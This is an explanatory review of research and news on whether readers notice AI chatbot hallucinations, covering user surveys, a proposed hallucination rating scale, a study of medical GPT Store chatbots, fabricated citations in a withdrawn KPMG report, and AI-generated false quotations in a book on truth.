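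The 38% is probably too high, because survey answers about good habits are weak evidence that people have them. Some participants said that they always verified answers but also admitted to accepting ChatGPT's summaries uncritically. Ding and colleagues recorded people's behavior in an experiment and found that they looked at the citations for only about one answer in ten. The two figures don't directly contradict each other, because people can also check an answer against their own knowledge or a separate search, and Ding's participants had nothing at stake.

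What prompts people to check an answer may matter more than how often they check. A quarter of the participants said that their checking depended on the consequences of a mistake, which is sensible. Others waited until they noticed a problem. One wrote, "I only verify them if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me." People who do this can catch crude errors, but they would not look up a threshold of 175 beats per minute that should have been 170. Of the participants who had noticed hallucinations, 58% had recognised them by the poor quality of the content.

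Of the participants, 68% said they had encountered a hallucination, 18% said they had not, and 14% were unsure. One unsure participant had noticed none but could not rule out being affected. No participant could rule out missed errors, because people can only report the errors they notice.

After people noticed errors in ChatGPT's answers, their trust in it stayed the same in 49% of cases, fell slightly in 20% and fell a lot in 31%. Part of that loss came from the survey itself, which showed participants a hallucination that shocked some of them. When asked what would help, 20% wanted answers to cite their sources consistently and 16% wanted clearer warnings. Experiments have found that citations raise trust even when few people open them, and that general warnings do little.

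### A questionnaire for readers

Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, argue that the usual error labels describe how a text relates to a reference but ignore how it affects the reader. An invented detail that a reader notices and discounts gets the same label as one that the reader believes and acts on. They propose a questionnaire with ten statements, two for each of five aspects of an answer. The statements below are shortened, and the last column gives the average scores from the first test.

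| Aspect | Positive statement | Negative statement | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | The response was reliable | The model often produced false information | 0.34 |
| Sources | Sources were easy to find and verify | Sources were often missing or invented | 0.18 |
| Logic | The reasoning was structured and based on facts | The reasoning had unfounded steps | 0.31 |
| Deceptiveness | False information was easy to recognise | The model presented false information confidently | 0.09 |
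| Response to guidance | I could get more accurate answers by prompting | The model ignored instructions and kept producing false information | 0.29 |

Readers rate each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). If p is the rating of the positive statement and n the rating of the negative one, the score for that aspect is

s = (p − n) / 4,

which runs from −1 to +1. The overall score is the average of the five. A second number, (p + n) / 4, shows whether the two ratings fit together. A reader who agrees that the response was reliable (+1) and disagrees that it was often false (−1) gets a score of 0.5 and a consistency value of 0. A reader who agrees with both statements gets a score of 0 and a consistency value of 0.5. Müller and colleagues treat values further than 0.25 from zero as a possible sign of uncertainty or misunderstanding.

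To validate the scale, 47 trained students guided 193 adults with no professional experience of AI through conversations with two of five commercial chatbots. In each conversation, participants asked at least three questions whose answers they knew or could easily check, and at least three trick questions. One trick question was to describe a fictional chemist's career and quote scientific articles that criticised his work. After each conversation, participants filled in the questionnaire, which took about four minutes. This produced 386 sets of ratings.

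The ratings were consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.87 out of a possible 1. Alpha measures how closely the answers to a questionnaire's items rise and fall together. The trick questions probably raised it, because they made the ratings vary more than in ordinary use, and more variation tends to increase alpha. Müller and colleagues point this out and call for a new estimate under natural conditions. Most of the students (87%) reported that participants had understood the statements.

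Participants were more critical of how the chatbots presented errors than of how often they made them. In 43.8% of the ratings, participants agreed that the chatbot had presented false information in a confident and misleading way. In 22.8%, they agreed that it had frequently produced false information.

Nobody established which of the answers were true, so the test shows that the questionnaire produces orderly ratings, but not that they track a chatbot's real accuracy. A reader who misses every error will give an unreliable chatbot a high score. Müller and colleagues accept this as part of measuring perceived reliability. But the scale does not fill the gap they identify, because it cannot distinguish a reader who was shown no errors from one who was shown errors and believed them. Even the questionnaire's statement that false information was easy to recognise has this problem, because readers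 can judge it only from the false information they recognised.

The researchers have specified a test that could settle some of this. Experts would check the facts in at least 200 recorded conversations, and their findings would be compared with readers' ratings. The researchers expect a correlation of at least 0.40 and say they would have to rename or restructure the scale if the correlation were below 0.20. They also predict that readers will overrate chatbots whose errors sound confident. If readers also marked the sentences they doubted, the same recordings would show what share of errors readers catch in their own conversations.

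### Popular medical chatbots

Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood (2026), in *Do No Harm?*, looked in usage data for signs that users notice errors. In January 2026 they found 6,233 medical chatbots in OpenAI's GPT Store, which offers custom versions of ChatGPT made by outside developers. They tested 1,500 of these, including the 1,000 with the most conversations, by asking each one a medical exam question five times. They scored the answers with four automatic measures and, for the top 1,000, compared the scores with the number of conversations.

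| Measure | What it is based on | Correlation with number of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| G-Eval | Gemini 3.1 Pro's rating of accuracy, completeness and three other qualities | −0.03 |
| BARTScore | how likely a language model would be to write the answer, given the question | −0.02 |
| Cosine similarity | closeness in meaning between the answer and the question | −0.03 |
| Semantic entropy | the chatbot's uncertainty about its own words | 0.01 |

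The correlations with positive and negative reviews were also close to zero, between −0.04 and 0.07. Ogundoyin and colleagues conclude that users rarely recognise or penalise clinical errors. But a measure that fails to detect errors would also show no correlation, even if users noticed and penalised them.

Three of the four measures are poorly suited to detecting errors. BARTScore and cosine similarity compare the answer with the question, not with a correct answer. An answer that repeats the patient's symptoms and names the wrong disease could score higher than one that gives only the right diagnosis. Semantic entropy, as the paper defines it, requires the probabilities the chatbot assigned to its words. The researchers used the ordinary web interface and say they did not use such probabilities, so it is unclear what they calculated.

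The measures also give conflicting rankings. Among ten open medical models that the researchers tested for comparison, MedAlpaca tied with Apollo for the best BARTScore and cosine similarity but had the second-lowest G-Eval rating. The tied scores match to the fourth decimal place and the two models also have identical entropy, which looks like an error in the table.

G-Eval comes closest to a real check. Human reviewers examined the results for 300 chatbots and agreed with the automatic scoring in at least 90.5% of cases. But the scores vary so little that a correlation would be hard to detect. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average across all 1,500 chatbots was 0.92. About a quarter scored 0.8 or lower, and given the overall average, that quarter must have averaged at least 0.70. Five chatbots scored 0 because they declined to give medical advice, which is arguably safer than answering.

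How much could a noisy score hide? With 1,000 chatbots, chance can move a correlation by about 0.06 in either direction, so the correlation between G-Eval and popularity is unlikely to be above 0.03. Random error shrinks a correlation according to the formula

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability,

where reliability is the share of the variation in the scores that reflects real differences in accuracy. If accuracy and popularity had a true correlation of 0.3, the reliability of G-Eval would have to be below 1% to bring the observed figure down to 0.03. A true correlation of 0.1 could disappear at a reliability of about 7%.

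Reliability could be this low here. Many of these chatbots probably run on the same underlying model. If so, they hardly differ in accuracy, and users have little basis for telling them apart. One exam question is also a poor measure of a chatbot that people consult on diets or skin care. Still, given the calculation, a strong link between accuracy and popularity in the store seems unlikely.

This does not by itself show that users don't notice errors. People choose a chatbot by its name and its place in the store before reading any of its answers. Someone who notices a mistake may stop using the chatbot without writing a review, or may carry on as before, like the half of Ryser's participants whose trust did not change.

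Reviews are too scarce to help much. Of the 6,233 chatbots, 5,660 had no ratings, including at least 427 of the top 1,000. Of the 573 with ratings, 536 averaged four stars or more. The numbers of positive and negative reviews both correlated strongly with the number of conversations (nearly 1.00 and 0.97), so they mainly measure how many people used the chatbot. The share of reviews that are negative would be a fairer test. Ogundoyin and colleagues' claim that less reliable chatbots often received more positive feedback appears to rest on correlations of about −0.03, which are indistinguishable from zero.

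Other evidence suggests that users notice some errors. According to Müller and colleagues, Massenon and colleagues studied app store reviews and found recurring complaints about fabricated content, invented sources and chatbots that failed to correct themselves when asked. Researchers can't tell from these complaints what share of errors users notice. To measure that, they would need the conversations themselves, with the errors marked, so they could see whether users objected, asked again or went on as if nothing were wrong.

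### Forty-five citations in a KPMG report

In October 2025, KPMG released *Total Experience*, a report on how companies around the world serve their customers. Its case studies said that many of these companies used AI agents. The report stayed online until June 2026, when several of the organisations in it told the Financial Times that their descriptions were wrong or misleading. Constantin (2026) reports in *KPMG pulled its AI report after UBS, the NHS, and others said* that KPMG withdrew it and began an investigation.

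The newspaper was following up an analysis by GPTZero, which sells a tool for finding false citations. The table compares four of KPMG's claims with the organisations' responses, as reported in International Accounting Bulletin's *KPMG drops AI report after false case studies exposed*, and with the results of GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations*.

| Organisation | KPMG's claim about its AI agents | Response | Cited source, according to GPTZero |
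|---|---|---|---|
| UBS | They work across investment advice, risk management and compliance | "factually incorrect" | does not describe agents |
| Swiss Federal Railways | They help travellers plan, book and optimise journeys | "not accurate" | does not mention AI agents |
| Transport for London | They predict and manage congestion | "misleading" | does not mention AI agents |
| NHS Greater Manchester | They predict readmissions, triage patients and automate referrals | "doesn't really align" with its press release | does not mention AI agents |

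A grounding check could justifiably have flagged all four claims before publication, since none of the sources supports them. The newspaper looked into passages that GPTZero had already flagged, so these cases don't independently measure how well such a check works, and the table would omit any false claims that GPTZero missed.

GPTZero assessed all 45 of the report's citations in two ways. It checked whether each citation accurately described a real source, and whether the most likely source supported KPMG's claim. Counting its verdicts together gives this picture:

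| Citation | Source supports the claim | Partly supports it | Does not support it | Source not identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1 | 2 | 2 | |
| Doubtful, usually a wrong title | 5 | 1 | 6 | |
| Hallucinated details | 6 | 4 | 6 | |
| Too vague to trace | | | | 12 |
| Total | 12 | 7 | 14 | 12 |

Citation accuracy was a poor guide to whether the source supported the claim. Only one of the five accurate citations led to a source that fully supported KPMG's claim, compared with 11 of the 28 that were flawed but traceable. The claim about UBS accurately cited a magazine article about the bank's use of a Microsoft AI platform, so a tool that only confirms that sources exist would have accepted it. It would have flagged a claim about Škoda's voice assistant because the citation had the wrong title and date, even though the source supported the claim.

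Some cases would have been difficult for a grounding check too. One source, about the Dutch telecoms company KPN, uses "agents" to mean human staff, and a detector that relies on shared wording might have accepted it. Another case study described the Austrian electricity company Verbund as using AI agents to coordinate household appliances and electric car charging. The likely source is a press release about Verbund's investment in Qurrent, a Swedish start-up whose platform serves commercial and industrial customers. The names and subject match, so a detector would have to detect that the technology belongs to a different company and serves a different kind of customer.

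Twelve citations were too vague to trace, so a detector would have no source to check their claims against. It could only mark those claims as unsupported, and an editor would then have to ask the authors where they came from.

GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding false citations, and it assigned the labels itself. Some are debatable. For example, it gave one source about Mercedes-Benz only "partial support", arguing that a human researcher would be unlikely to choose such a poor source, but that doesn't affect what the source supports. Still, the responses from the four organisations back up GPTZero's overall finding, and its counts would have to be very wrong for the report to look sound.

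The company states that its tool catches 99 of 100 flawed citations but has a higher rate of false alarms, because it flags anything it cannot verify online. In a document with few bad citations, many of its flags would be wrong. In KPMG's report, 40 of the 45 citations were flawed, so even a detector that flagged every citation would have been right 89% of the time. An editor who looked up five citations at random would almost certainly have found a flawed one.

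GPTZero suspects that nobody at KPMG did so. It also suspects that a language model found the case studies and wrote the citations, though the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) describes both the system used and the extent of AI involvement as unconfirmed. KPMG responded that it takes the accuracy of its publications seriously. In May 2026, EY withdrew a report on loyalty schemes after researchers alleged that it contained fabricated data and references. Both firms had published surveys in which many people failed to check AI output.

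Trade publications and a large Czech newspaper covered the report, and some repeated its claims, including that 55% of chief executives ranked AI as their top investment priority. In a survey of chief executives that KPMG published the same month, 71% called AI a top priority. The two figures may come from different research, but the difference also gave readers outside KPMG a reason to check the report.

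GPTZero also found ChatGPT and Gemini citing the report in their answers. While the report was online, a detector that searched the web for evidence about UBS and AI agents could have retrieved KPMG's own page. If the detector accepted retrieved pages as accurate, it would have marked the false claim as supported. GPTZero's chief executive, Edward Tian, told the Financial Times that such reports "poison the well of information".

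### Invented quotations in *The Future of Truth*

Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a book about AI's effects on truth, came out on 12 May 2026. Within a week, the New York Times had asked him about quotations that looked false or misattributed, and he confirmed that AI tools had produced the errors. Rosenbaum (2026) later reported that 26 quotations did not hold up, in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*. The book had been through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes.

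In the acknowledgements, he disclosed that he had used ChatGPT and Claude in research, writing and editing. He has also said that he marked the information that came from AI in his notes and sent it to a fact-checker. The people who missed the errors therefore included an author writing about this danger and a fact-checker who knew which material came from AI. One possible reason is that fact-checkers could traditionally assume that a writer had copied a direct quotation word for word from its source.

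The known errors differ in ways that matter for detection:

| Person quoted | What was wrong | What a check would need to do |
|---|---|---|
| Kara Swisher, technology journalist | She denies having said it | look for the words in anything she has published or said |
| Meredith Broussard, author of *Artificial Unintelligence* | The words came from an interview, not from her book | compare the quotation with the source named |
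| Lee McIntyre, author | Several words were invented, though the quotation reflected his views | compare the quotation word for word |
| Lisa Feldman Barrett, scientist | She considers it a misrepresentation of her views | compare its meaning with her published work |

The quotation credited to Swisher compares an advanced language model to a mirror that reflects people's own morality. FlowingData's *Book about future of truth contains generated quotes* (2026) reproduces it from the Times, along with her reply that she "never said that". Swisher could reject the quotation at once, but a technology journalist could plausibly have written it, and an editor comparing it with what they knew of her would have had little reason to object.

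A detector based on entailment would probably catch Barrett's quotation if it had the right passage from her work. It would probably accept McIntyre's, because the meaning is right. It might also accept Broussard's if it searched the whole web and found the interview, since the words are hers and only the source is wrong. Checking the McIntyre and Broussard quotations for an exact match in the named source works better than using a language model, takes almost no compute and needs no threshold.

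An exact comparison requires the text of the source, however, and books and recordings are often not online. A failed search for Swisher's words would not prove that she never said them. A detector that flags everything it can't find will flag many true statements, which would be a serious weakness for most claims. This is less of a problem for quotations, because a writer who uses one should be able to produce its source. An editor can reasonably hold back any quotation that lacks one, even though it may be genuine.

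Such checking was feasible at the time. *Wired* published an excerpt from the book two days after its release and later said it had verified every quotation in the excerpt as part of its normal fact-checking. Rosenbaum has since suggested that fact-checking for books researched with AI should probably require tracing quotations to their sources, and perhaps include AI tools that compare citations with the original material.
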